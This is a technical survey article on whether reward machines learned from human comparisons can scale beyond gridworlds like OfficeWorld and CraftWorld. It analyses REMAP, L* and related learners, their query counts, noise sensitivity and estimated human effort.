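# Can reward machines learned from human preferences scale beyond toy domains?

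## Reward machines, comparisons and what scaling would require

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When a task has several stages, such as fetching an object and then delivering it, the right reward depends on what the agent has already done. One way to specify such a reward is a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks the stages of the task and gives reward as the agent completes them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, with machines that a programmer writes by hand. Other researchers have since tried to learn the machines, some of them from comparisons, which are answers saying which of two behaviours is better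 or that they are equally good. Most tests so far have used small grid-shaped environments, events that the researchers chose in advance, and a program that answers in place of a person and never makes a mistake.

### From rewards to machines

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

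In this model the reward depends only on the current step. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier parts of the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The usual example is OfficeWorld, a simulated office floor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and the state is its position. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office, a decoration that breaks if stepped on, or one of four marked places, A to D. In the coffee task the agent earns 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. Moving into the office cell therefore earns 1 only if the agent has already been to the coffee machine, so the reward cannot be a function of position and action alone.

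Reward machines avoid this by working with events. A proposition is a yes-or-no event symbol, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". OfficeWorld has eight propositions. An event detector (called a labelling function in the papers) takes each step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of propositions that hold. The sets from a whole trajectory, in order, form its label sequence.

In the definition Parac and colleagues use, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δu, δr, u0, uA, uR⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, each standing for a stage of the task, and P is the set of propositions. The function δu : U × 2^P → U gives the next machine state from the current one and the set of propositions that hold, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. The function δr : U × U → ℝ gives the reward for moving from one machine state to another. The machine starts in u0 and ends in uA if the agent completes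 the task, or in uR if the agent fails beyond recovery, for instance by breaking a decoration in the version of the task that forbids it.

Parac and colleagues give a short trajectory for the coffee task. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left, steps back, and walks down to the office:

| Agent's position | Propositions that hold | Machine state, before → after | Reward |
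|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6), start | none | u0 → u0 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | coffee | u0 → u1 | 0 |
| (4, 6) | none | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| (4, 5) | none | u1 → u1 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | office | u1 → uA | 1 |

The agent stands on cell (4, 6) twice, and its best next move is left the first time and down the second. To choose correctly, it needs to know the machine state as well as its position. In general, the event detector L extracts propositions from the step (s, a, s′), and δu gives the next machine state from those propositions and the current machine state u. Under action a, the pair (s, u) therefore moves to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δu(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability zero otherwise. The reward is δr(u, u′). Neither expression depends on earlier steps, so the reward is Markovian over S × U, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply to the pairs. The coffee task has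 at most 216 pairs, since there are 108 cells and two unfinished machine states.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) show in *Reward Machines* that a finite reward machine can express sequences, loops, conditions and steps allowed in any order, which is everything that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It cannot keep a count that has no upper bound.

### Replaying experience from every machine state

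Having the machine also speeds up learning a policy. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates q(s, u, a), the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in the pair (s, u). After each step it moves that estimate toward r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Ordinarily each step updates one estimate. But the agent's movement through the building does not depend on the machine state, so a learner that has the machine can use each real step to update the estimates for every machine state. For each one, it calculates the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines.

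Suppose the agent enters the office before it has found any coffee. With plain Q-learning, it learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. With replay, it also updates its estimates for u1, where arriving at the office gives a reward of 1, so it starts learning the delivery route before it has ever fetched coffee. The tabular version still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. Replay requires more computation, with one update per machine state at every step, and it does not always help. When Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a simulated running robot a chain of checkpoints with a single large reward at the end, replay helped in some runs and not in others.

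In the original 2018 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested an earlier form of this idea on two gridworlds. In OfficeWorld the agent had four tasks, including the coffee delivery and a patrol of A, B, C and D. Over 30 independent trials their method learned to solve all four optimally, while plain Q-learning had not done so when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Hierarchical methods, which train a separate skill for each event and then choose among the skills, learned quickly but settled on worse policies. The other environment was a Minecraft-like grid, now usually called CraftWorld, with ten crafting tasks on ten random maps. Making a plank takes two events (get wood, use the toolshed). Getting a gem takes five, and the agent may collect the iron at any time before it uses the toolshed. The new method also outperformed the others in this environment. In both gridworlds the researchers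 wrote the machines themselves and read the events directly off the map, so the results concern the use of a correct machine and provide no evidence about learning one from people.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

To learn a reward from people's comparisons, one needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical basis for reward models. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score lets the scores take any value. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to video clips of an agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long. The score R of a clip is the sum of the predicted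 rewards of its steps:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward function to make people's actual answers as probable as possible, with a tie counting half for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits how far one careless answer can shift the fit.

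Their reward function was a neural reward model, a neural network trained to score behaviour. It scored each step from the current observation and action (the last four observations in Atari games). This would not suffice for the coffee task with only positions as input, though networks with memory can handle such tasks. R in the formula could also be the total reward that a reward machine gives over a label sequence. But a reward machine is harder to fit, because a network's weights can shift a little with each answer, whereas a machine's states and transitions can't be added or removed gradually.

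### Asking for a machine: the L* algorithm

An older method from automata theory finds discrete structure by asking well-chosen questions. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm learns a finite automaton from a teacher, meaning whoever or whatever answers the learner's questions. In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence and asks for its exact output. In the original setting, that output is whether the sequence belongs to the target language, and for a reward machine, it is the reward the sequence produces. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposal fails.

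The learner keeps the answers in a table. Each row is a sequence of events so far, each column is a possible continuation, and each cell holds the output for the two joined together. Rows that agree in every column count as the same machine state. Before proposing a machine, the learner checks that every one-event extension of a row matches some existing row ("closed"), and that rows that match each other still match after each possible next event ("consistent"). If either check fails, it asks more membership queries and enlarges the table.

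On the coffee task, the learner starts with a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample "coffee, office". The empty sequence and the sequence "coffee" have identical rows because neither has produced a reward, but adding "office" gives a reward of 0 after the empty sequence and 1 after "coffee". The learner adds "office" as a column, which makes the rows differ, so u0 and u1 become distinct machine states. If breaking a decoration ends the task, a later counterexample such as "decoration, coffee, office" reveals the failed state in the same way.

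*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives upper limits on the number of queries an efficient variant needs. For a machine with m states and an alphabet of k symbols, the limits are m equivalence queries and m²(1 + k) membership queries, plus a small number for analysing counterexamples. A reward machine's symbols are sets of propositions, so eight propositions make 256 symbols, and the limit on membership queries for a four-state reward machine for the coffee task is 4,112. If the learner knows that no OfficeWorld cell carries two marks, only nine of those sets can occur and the limit drops to 160. Real runs may need far fewer queries, but answering thousands of them would be much more work for a person than for a program.

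It is also awkward to ask people for exact outputs. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, argue that people are better at comparing than at giving specific numbers, and their algorithm REMAP replaces the membership queries of L* with comparisons. REMAP keeps the equivalence queries, which may be harder to answer, since "yes" is correct only if the proposed machine is right on every possible sequence.

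### What reward machines are supposed to offer

Researchers credit reward machines with inspectability, an auditable task structure and sample efficiency. Inspectability means that a person can read off what the machine rewards. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes reward machines as "expressive, interpretable specifications", and Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, count an interpretable picture of the task among the benefits of their variant. An auditable structure also lets a person trace every reward to its cause. The table for the coffee task serves as a small audit log, and a designer can check on the diagram that no route to the reward passes through a broken decoration.

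Neither claim covers how the propositions are detected. An edge marked "coffee" means whatever the event detector classifies as coffee, and if the detector is itself a neural network, part of the opacity has only moved into the detector. Whether readers of such a diagram would notice a mistake in it is a separate empirical question.

Sample efficiency can refer to the number of human answers needed to learn the reward or the number of environment steps needed to then learn a policy. The gridworld results of Toro Icarte and colleagues concern environment steps. Their experiments used no human answers because the researchers supplied the reward machine. Christiano and colleagues tried to reduce the number of human answers. Their contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours and covered less than 1% of the agent's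 interactions with the environment. A learned reward machine could well save many environment steps and still need more human answers than a neural reward model would.

### The dimensions of scale

"Toy domain" can mean several things, and a method may improve on one of them without improving on the rest. The most obvious measure is the number of machine states. The coffee task needs four, but the number can grow quickly. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) discusses tasks such as "visit all yellow checkpoints, in any order", for which an ordinary reward machine must track which checkpoints the agent has visited. Two checkpoints have four possible subsets, and ten have 1,024. Learning also gets harder. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) points out that deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits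 a fixed set of recorded attempts is NP-complete, and that solving this exactly with modern logic solvers does not scale to large problems. L* avoids this particular difficulty because it chooses its own questions, but it needs a teacher willing to answer them.

The number of propositions also matters, since each new one doubles the number of sets of propositions the machine might have to read. Ardon and colleagues give a formula for the number of candidate rules for edge conditions in one common learning method, which searches over logical rules. With four machine states, eight propositions and one edge allowed between each pair of states, the formula gives 96 candidates. Doubling the numbers of states and propositions gives 1,344, and the learner has to search among combinations of these candidates. They conclude that learning "quickly becomes unfeasible" as these quantities grow.

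Methods also differ in where their propositions come from. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues learned machines from the agent's own experience, but their method still required a given set of detectors as its vocabulary. Krug and Neider object that a user must build a suitable event detector for each environment and task, and their machines test formulas on the raw observation instead. *RM-VLM* starts from task descriptions in natural language and grounds the machine in vision. A method that finds its own events solves a harder problem than one that is given propositions such as "coffee" and "office", even if both produce the same machine.

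Detectors make mistakes outside a simulator. If the detector misses the visit to the coffee machine, the reward machine stays in u0 and a correct delivery earns no reward. Parac and colleagues call the assumption of perfect detection a key limitation of most methods for learning reward machines, because detection errors also lead the learner to a wrong machine. The answers can also be wrong. The Bradley–Terry model treats a surprising answer as noise and averages over it, but L* treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong one can split a machine state in two or merge two that should be separate.

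Human effort is the hardest dimension to measure, since it includes choosing the events, building the detectors, answering the questions and checking the finished machine. Papers that report effort usually count the questions. An algorithm can ask few questions and still depend on detectors that a programmer had to write and test for each new environment.

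## The REMAP algorithm on two gridworlds

REMAP is the main demonstration that a learner can build a complete reward machine from comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues published a first version in 2023 and a revision in May 2025 that used far fewer comparisons. REMAP follows L* except in how it fills the table's cells.

REMAP learns a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with an output attached to each state. A reward machine attaches its rewards to transitions instead, but either kind can be converted into the other, sometimes by adding an extra state. The output of a sequence is the output of the state where it ends, which for a reward machine is the reward for the last step. The learner and the teacher both start with the set of possible outputs and a shared alphabet, in which each letter stands for one set of propositions.

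### A table of unknowns

A comparison doesn't reveal a sequence's output, so REMAP puts an unknown in each cell and records what the teacher's answers imply about the unknowns. If the teacher prefers one sequence to another, the preferred sequence's unknown is larger, and if the teacher calls them equally good, the two unknowns are equal.

The paper's small example has two letters, a and b, and two outputs, 0 and 1. A sequence earns 1 if it is zero or more a's followed by a single b. So b, ab and aab earn 1, while a, ba and bb earn 0. In a reward machine with a single proposition p, b would mean that p holds and a would mean that it does not. The machine would output 1 the first time p holds and 0 afterwards.

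The learner starts with the empty sequence, a, and b, and sorts them by asking for comparisons. The teacher answers that the empty sequence and a are equally good and that b is better. In a step called unification, the learner then chooses one unknown to represent all those it knows to be equal and substitutes it throughout the table. This leaves two unknowns, x and y, with x < y. The learner can then tell whether two rows match without knowing the values in them.

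The learner then checks whether the table is closed and consistent. It is not closed, because the row for b contains y, while the only row accepted as a machine state so far, that of the empty sequence, contains x. The learner accepts b as a second state, adds the extensions ba and bb, and finds by comparison that both equal x. Every extension now matches an accepted row, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, since the two accepted rows differ.

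The learner now has the states and transitions of a machine, but its rewards are still the unknowns x and y. The learner passes the recorded inequalities to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions, and requires each value to be one of the possible outputs. With outputs 0 and 1, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. If 5 were also a possible output, there would be three solutions, and the learner would have to propose one even though the inequalities don't determine which is right.

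The learner submits this two-state machine in an equivalence query. The machine goes back to its start state after ba, so it wrongly outputs 1 for bab. The teacher rejects the machine and returns bab with the correct output, 0. The learner then includes rows for bab and its prefixes. The table is now inconsistent because the empty sequence and ba have matching rows, but appending b gives y for the first and x for the second. To separate them, the learner adds b as a column and makes the comparison queries needed to fill it.

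| Sequence so far | Nothing added | b added | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, a | x | y | waiting for b |
| b | y | x | just rewarded |
| ba, bb, baa, bab, baba, babb | x | x | halted |

The table has three different rows, so the second proposal has three machine states, and the teacher accepts it. The whole run uses two equivalence queries and 14 distinct sequences.

### What the theorems guarantee

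Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops, and that with exact equivalence queries it returns the correct machine with the fewest possible states. Their project page gives the intuition for why it stops. Each time the teacher rejects a proposal, the next one has more states, or the learner knows the true value of one more output, or both. Neither number falls. The learner starts with one state and no known values, and can reach at most n states, the size of the smallest correct machine, and one known value for each possible output. This gives at most n + |outputs| − 1 equivalence queries. The small example used two equivalence queries, within its limit of four.

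The limit on comparisons comes from counting the sequences in the table. A counterexample of length m adds at most m accepted rows, and the closedness check adds fewer than n. The table has at most n columns, and the learner extends every accepted row by every letter. The number of distinct sequences is therefore at most

(n + m(n + |outputs| − 1)) × (1 + |inputs|) × n

where |inputs| is the size of the alphabet. REMAP sorts the sequences with randomised quicksort, a standard method whose cost grows roughly as N ln N for N items. The theorem accordingly puts the number of comparisons at O(mn² ln(mn²)). This expression treats the sizes of the alphabet and the output set as constants, which hides the factor that grows fastest when someone adds propositions.

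Hsiung and colleagues note that exact equivalence queries may be infeasible when the teacher and the learner share no way of representing the task. They propose that the teacher instead test random sequences and accept the machine if none exposes an error. This gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − d, the final machine is wrong on at most a fraction ε of sequences drawn from the same distribution. To achieve this, the teacher must test at least (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2) sequences, rounded up, at the k-th equivalence query. With ε and d both at 5%, that is 74 sequences at the first query and 130 at the fifth.

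A reward machine can have an error rate below 5% and still be useless. The coffee task has three propositions (coffee, office and decoration). If each letter is drawn uniformly from the eight possible sets, a quarter of the letters contain coffee without a decoration and move the task forward, half contain a decoration and end it, and the remaining quarter change nothing. The same proportions hold for the office once the agent has coffee. If the sequences have random lengths averaging five letters, as in the experiments, only 1 in 64 ends in a reward, so a machine that never gives a reward is right on 98.4% of sequences. It would pass a test of 25 random sequences about two times in three, and a test of 500 less than once in a thousand. For tasks with rare rewards, the guarantee is of little use unless ε is much smaller than the share of rewarded sequences.

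### Tests on 14 tasks

Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each of the four OfficeWorld tasks and ten CraftWorld tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues had introduced along with reward machines. A program that held the true reward machine answered REMAP's queries in place of a person. To compare two sequences, the program ran both through the true machine and compared the final outputs. For an equivalence query, it tested random sequences and returned the first one on which the proposed machine failed.

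One of their two measures of success was the share of runs in which the learned machine was isomorphic to the true one, meaning identical except for the names of its states. They estimated this by counting a machine as isomorphic if it gave the right output for every sequence in a large test set. Some of the sequences were random, and others were built to follow the transitions written into the true machine. The set held about 36,000 sequences for each of the simpler tasks and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for six of the CraftWorld tasks.

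The other measure was regret, the reward an agent loses by training on the learned machine instead of the true one. Hsiung and colleagues trained ten policies on each learned machine, using the replay method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, for 200,000 steps in OfficeWorld and 2 million in CraftWorld. They compared the average reward per step with that of policies trained on the true machine. As the ideal teacher tested more random sequences per equivalence query, the share of learned machines isomorphic to the true one approached 1 and regret approached 0 on all 14 tasks.

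The tasks are modest, though the abstract also concludes that REMAP "scales to large automata". The longest is getting a gem in CraftWorld, which Toro Icarte and colleagues list as five events: get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed, use the axe. The iron can come early, so counting the combinations gives about nine machine states in Moore form. Hsiung and colleagues had to add more, because six of the original CraftWorld machines did not specify a single next state when two events happened in the same step. In separate experiments on simple letter patterns, they show runs on machines with 3 to 14 states and a two-letter alphabet. The evidence therefore covers machines with perhaps a dozen states, whereas visiting ten checkpoints in any order needs over a thousand.

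The alphabets were probably small too. Hsiung and colleagues show their sizes only in a plot, but the task list gives a good indication. OfficeWorld has eight propositions, and no task uses all of them. The coffee task uses three, and the patrol of A, B, C and D uses five, counting the decorations. The CraftWorld tasks use between two and five. If each task's alphabet contained only the events it uses, the experiments had between 4 and 32 letters. Such an alphabet already gives the learner the events that matter, which are a good part of what a person would want to teach it.

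### From comparisons to hours of work

The first version of REMAP compared every pair of sequences in the table. For N distinct sequences this takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a table of 1,000. The revised version sorts the sequences, and Hsiung and colleagues fitted the measured number of comparisons to 0.2114 N ln N. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, a reduction of more than 99%. L* would need one membership query per sequence, so replacing exact outputs with comparisons raises the number of questions by less than half for 1,000 sequences and nearly doubles it for 10,000.

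Quicksort needs roughly 2N ln N comparisons when all N items differ, almost ten times the fitted figure. The fitted figure is probably lower because these tasks have very few reward values, so most sequences tie, and any sequence that ties with the one used to split the list needs no further sorting. A reward with many distinct values would lose this advantage. The formula also can't hold for tables of fewer than about 110 sequences, where it gives fewer than N − 1 comparisons, the minimum needed to connect every sequence to the rest.

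Suppose a person needs ten seconds to read two short lists of events and decide between them. A table of 1,000 sequences would then take about 4 hours, within the range that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on a task, and a table of 10,000 would take about 54 hours. The ten seconds is a guess, and the totals scale in proportion to it.

The table's size depends heavily on the alphabet. In Moore form, the coffee task has four machine states: before coffee, after coffee, delivered and halted. With two outputs and counterexamples of up to five letters, the bound on distinct sequences is (4 + 5 × 5) × (1 + |inputs|) × 4, or 116 × (1 + |inputs|). Three propositions give 8 input letters and a bound of 1,044 sequences. Using all eight OfficeWorld propositions gives 256 letters and raises the bound to 29,812 for the same task.

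| Distinct sequences | Comparing every pair (2023) | Sorting (2025 fit) | Time for sorting, at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,460 | 4 hours |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 19,500 | 54 hours |
| 29,812 (bound for the coffee task, 256 letters) | 444 million | 64,900 | 180 hours |

These upper bounds are loose. The same formula gives 135 sequences for the two-letter example, but the run used 14. A complete table also has a minimum size, because it must contain the empty sequence and every letter after every machine state. For the coffee task, the minimum is 33 sequences with 8 letters and 1,025 with 256. Adding five irrelevant propositions therefore makes both the minimum and the maximum about 30 times larger.

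Much of this growth comes from combinations of events that never occur. Only nine of the 256 sets can occur in OfficeWorld, and restricting the alphabet to those nine lowers the bound to 1,160. However, someone has to know which sets are possible and supply them to the learner. A similar restriction may not be available in environments where events do coincide, such as when a robot sees several objects at once.

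The same minimum tests the claim about large automata more directly. A task with ten checkpoints in any order needs a machine with at least 1,024 states. Even if the agent can reach only one checkpoint at a time, which leaves 11 letters, the table holds more than 11,000 sequences. The fitted formula then gives about 22,000 comparisons, or some 60 hours of answers. If checkpoints can coincide, the minimum exceeds a million sequences. The theorem shows that REMAP's complexity is polynomial in the number of machine states, but the number of states and the size of the alphabet can both grow exponentially with the number of things in the task, to a scale where a program can answer the comparisons but a person can't.

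### What the teacher must supply

These estimates assume that a person can answer the questions. REMAP requires a total preorder over sequences, so the teacher must be able to compare any two, ties must be real ties, and the answers must be transitive. People's answers often aren't transitive when differences are small. Someone may see no difference between A and B or between B and C and still prefer A to C. Unification would merge all three, and a later answer that A is better than C would contradict the table. Sorting saves comparisons by inferring answers that the first version would have asked for, so such contradictions are harder to notice and a wrong answer can enter the reward machine undetected.

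REMAP's questions also differ from those in most work on human preferences. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors watched clips of an agent's actual behaviour. REMAP's teacher compares label sequences that the learner assembles from its table, many of which no agent could produce. With the full OfficeWorld alphabet, a question might concern an agent that is at the coffee machine, the office and a decoration at once. A person could learn rules for answering such questions, but would then be working out what a specification implies more than expressing a preference.

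A further difficulty is that the correct answer depends only on the output at the end of each sequence. In the two-letter example, b is better than ba because the reward arrives with b and the next step brings none. Likewise, in the coffee task, a delivery is better than the same delivery followed by one uneventful step, though most people would call these equally good, since the coffee arrives in both. If people judged whole sequences by total reward, they would be describing a different function. In a task that gives rewards repeatedly, such as an endless patrol, the total has no upper limit, so a finite set of outputs could not represent it.

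Comparisons alone don't determine the rewards. They give the order of the outputs, and the teacher fixes the numbers by supplying the true value of each counterexample, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Hsiung and colleagues mention weaker feedback, such as saying only that the proposed value is wrong or that the true value lies in some smaller set, but their analysis assumes the exact value, which rules out all the alternatives at once. They also define a looser form of equivalence in which the learned machine only has to rank sequences correctly. Little would be lost by using it for a task with one reward of 1 and zeros elsewhere, but with several rewards the loss could matter a great deal. For example, rewards of 1 and 2 have the same order as rewards of 1 and 10. An agent choosing between two quick small rewards and one slow large one may still behave differently under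 each pair.

Equivalence queries are probably the hardest part of the algorithm for a person to take over. In the sampled version, the teacher has to decide whether the proposed machine gives the right output for each random sequence, which amounts to answering a membership query. For the coffee task, with up to five equivalence queries and 5% for both ε and d, the formula requires up to 510 of these judgements in addition to the comparisons. As calculated above, even that many may not be enough to reject a machine that never gives a reward, since its error rate is below 5%.

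Letting a program look for the errors can reduce this burden. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, extends L* with a preference oracle (a source of comparisons) and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible moves by simulation, to find deviations that the oracle prefers to the current proposal. The algorithm also corrects the oracle when the proposal violates a given safety specification. It learns game policies rather than reward machines, and the paper tests it on the Taxi game, a small standard benchmark, and on a set of game-theoretic problems. The search finds useful counterexamples only if the program can easily simulate the game and consult the oracle, so the method still needs a teacher that answers many questions.

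Hsiung and colleagues suggest that preferences could also come from data on many people. For a car avoiding debris on a road, one could collect dashcam footage and rank each manoeuvre by how often drivers chose it. This gives a consistent order with well-defined ties. But the learner picks its own sequences, most of which would never appear in the footage, and the ranking would treat all of those as equally bad. A manoeuvre can also be common without being good.

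The 2023 version listed three directions for further work: more realistic models of preference, fewer queries, and feedback that varies in strength and informativeness. The revised version greatly reduced the number of queries by sorting. Its guarantees still assume a teacher who is perfectly consistent and gives the true value of every counterexample.

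## Learning from fixed, mixed or inconsistent answers

REMAP needs a teacher who compares any two sequences on request and never makes a mistake. Several other learners relax part of this requirement by mixing comparisons with yes-or-no labels, working from answers collected earlier, or allowing a comparison to mean something different. Programs, rather than people, gave the answers in almost all of the tests.

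### Mixing comparisons with labels

In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) learn an automaton that accepts good sequences and rejects bad ones, much like a reward machine with outputs 1 and 0. The teacher answers queries about whether a single sequence is good or which of two is better, and may call two sequences incomparable. The main assumption is that the teacher never prefers a bad sequence to a good one. The teacher can still prefer one good sequence to another, for example because the delivery is shorter, whereas REMAP would treat that preference as a difference in reward.

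Suppose one candidate automaton accepts sequence x and rejects y, while another does the reverse. If the teacher prefers x, the learner can discard the second candidate, because under that candidate the teacher would be preferring a rejected sequence to an accepted one. A comparison of x and y can't distinguish a candidate that accepts both from one that rejects both, so the learner still needs some labels.

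In the main test, a simulated robot started with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. It had to learn that after touching water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. Standard L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries. When a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, the new learner needed fewer labels but more questions overall. On average, it used about two extra comparisons for each label it saved.

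The learner needed many more comparisons for each label it saved on some of the Tomita languages, seven small benchmark automata. With labels weighted eight times as heavily as comparisons, it used nine comparisons to save about seven labels on the fifth language, but 79 to save six or seven on the seventh.

Shah and colleagues also learned an automaton with 40 states, but it only counted steps in a one-letter alphabet, and the learner relied on about 23 equivalence queries. A family of two-letter automata better shows how the amount of feedback needed grows with the number of states. Going from three states to six raised the average number of comparisons from 34 to 219 and the number of labels from 5 to 24. In all of these experiments, a program answered the learner's queries.

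### Learning from a fixed set of answers

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn from a fixed list of comparisons and ask no questions. Their machine gives each state a rank instead of a number, and some ranks may be incomparable. In their example, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower, and least wants it to pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips falls in between, as does pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids, and the supervisor does not rank these two outcomes against each other.

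A fixed list of answers is harder to learn from because the learner can't ask about missing cases. Suppose the data show that reaching the office earns a reward after sequence A but not after sequence C, and don't cover sequence B. A and C must then lead to different machine states, but B could lead to the same state as either. L* would query B. A learner limited to the list has to guess, and each guess restricts which other sequences can share a state.

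Finding the smallest automaton consistent with given positive and negative examples is NP-hard, a result for which Rahmani and Fu cite Gold's 1978 paper. They show that finding the smallest ranked machine consistent with given comparisons is no easier. Their proof turns any such set of examples into comparisons by treating all the positive examples as tied, all the negative ones as tied, and every positive example as preferred to every negative one. A ranked machine with at most k states fits these comparisons exactly when an ordinary automaton with at most k states fits the examples. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore find the smallest ranked machine in polynomial time in every case.

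The result concerns arbitrary data, but good data can make the problem easy. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges its nodes in a fixed order, rejecting any merge that would give one state two ranks. It never undoes an accepted merge, so it runs in polynomial time. It returns the correct minimal machine if the data cover every transition, distinguish every pair of different states, and determine the order of the ranks.

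A random sample must be large to meet these conditions. When Rahmani and Fu compared each sequence with half of the others, the algorithm recovered the bee robot's preferences from three of ten samples of 100 sequences. With 200 or more sequences, it succeeded on seven to ten of every ten samples. A sample of 200 involves about 10,000 comparisons, counting each pair once, or about 28 hours of work at ten seconds each. The alphabet had three letters, and a program generated every comparison from the true machine, without errors. The algorithm treats ties as transitive, so one false tie could wrongly merge two whole groups of sequences.

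*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) shows how quickly computing time can grow. The paper compares its own learner, which also merges states, with two methods that turn the problem into a different kind of optimisation, one using integer linear programming and the other a hidden Markov model. All three learned from recorded attempts that included the rewards, which is more information than comparisons provide.

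| Grid | Stages in the task | State merging | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 3 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4×4 | 4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5×5 | 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

Wu and colleagues then ran their method on a 25×25 grid, where it took about seven minutes with 1,000 recorded attempts and 70 minutes with 10,000. The reward machine it found had only two states. A second machine, with seven states, tracked hidden facts about where the agent could move. The result shows that the method can work on a large map, but it provides little evidence about complicated rewards. The method also requires a deterministic environment and good recordings.

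### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose a person gets 5% of comparisons wrong, about the rate that Christiano and colleagues' model implies for clear-cut pairs. REMAP needs roughly 1,460 comparisons for a table of 1,000 sequences, so about 73 would be wrong. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.95^1,460, or about 3 in 10^33.

Asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer helps a great deal. The majority is wrong only if at least five of the nine answers are wrong, which has probability

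Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k) ≈ 0.000033

All 1,460 majorities are then right with a probability of about 95%. The price is about 13,100 answers. The number of repetitions rises quickly if people are less reliable:

| Error rate | Expected errors in 1,460 answers | Repetitions for 95% confidence | Total answers | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 9 | 13,140 | 37 hours |
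| 10% | 146 | 15 | 21,900 | 61 hours |
| 20% | 292 | 35 | 51,100 | 142 hours |

Stopping once one answer has five votes gives the same result as always asking nine times. At a 5% error rate, it reduces the total to about 7,700 answers, or 21 hours.

For these learners, it is still unclear which row of the table applies to people. Shah and colleagues cite three studies to support their view that people mislabel comparisons less often than single examples, but they give no error rate. One way to estimate the rate is to show two people the same pairs and count how often they disagree. If each person errs independently with probability e, and the only answers are "better" and "worse", they will disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Disagreement on 9.5% of the pairs would imply an error rate of 5%, and disagreement on 25% would imply a rate of about 15%. The estimate fails if the two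 people want different things, because they can then disagree without either being mistaken, or if they make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers.

Asking fewer questions also protects against errors. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, learn formulas in temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery". Their learner uses labels instead of comparisons and needs no equivalence queries. It lists every formula up to a certain size, discards those that conflict with the labels, and asks for the label of a sequence that two of the remaining formulas would classify differently. With a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target formulas when it checked every remaining formula. It needed ten initial labels, plus an average of 6.2 more when it could choose any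 sequence of events.

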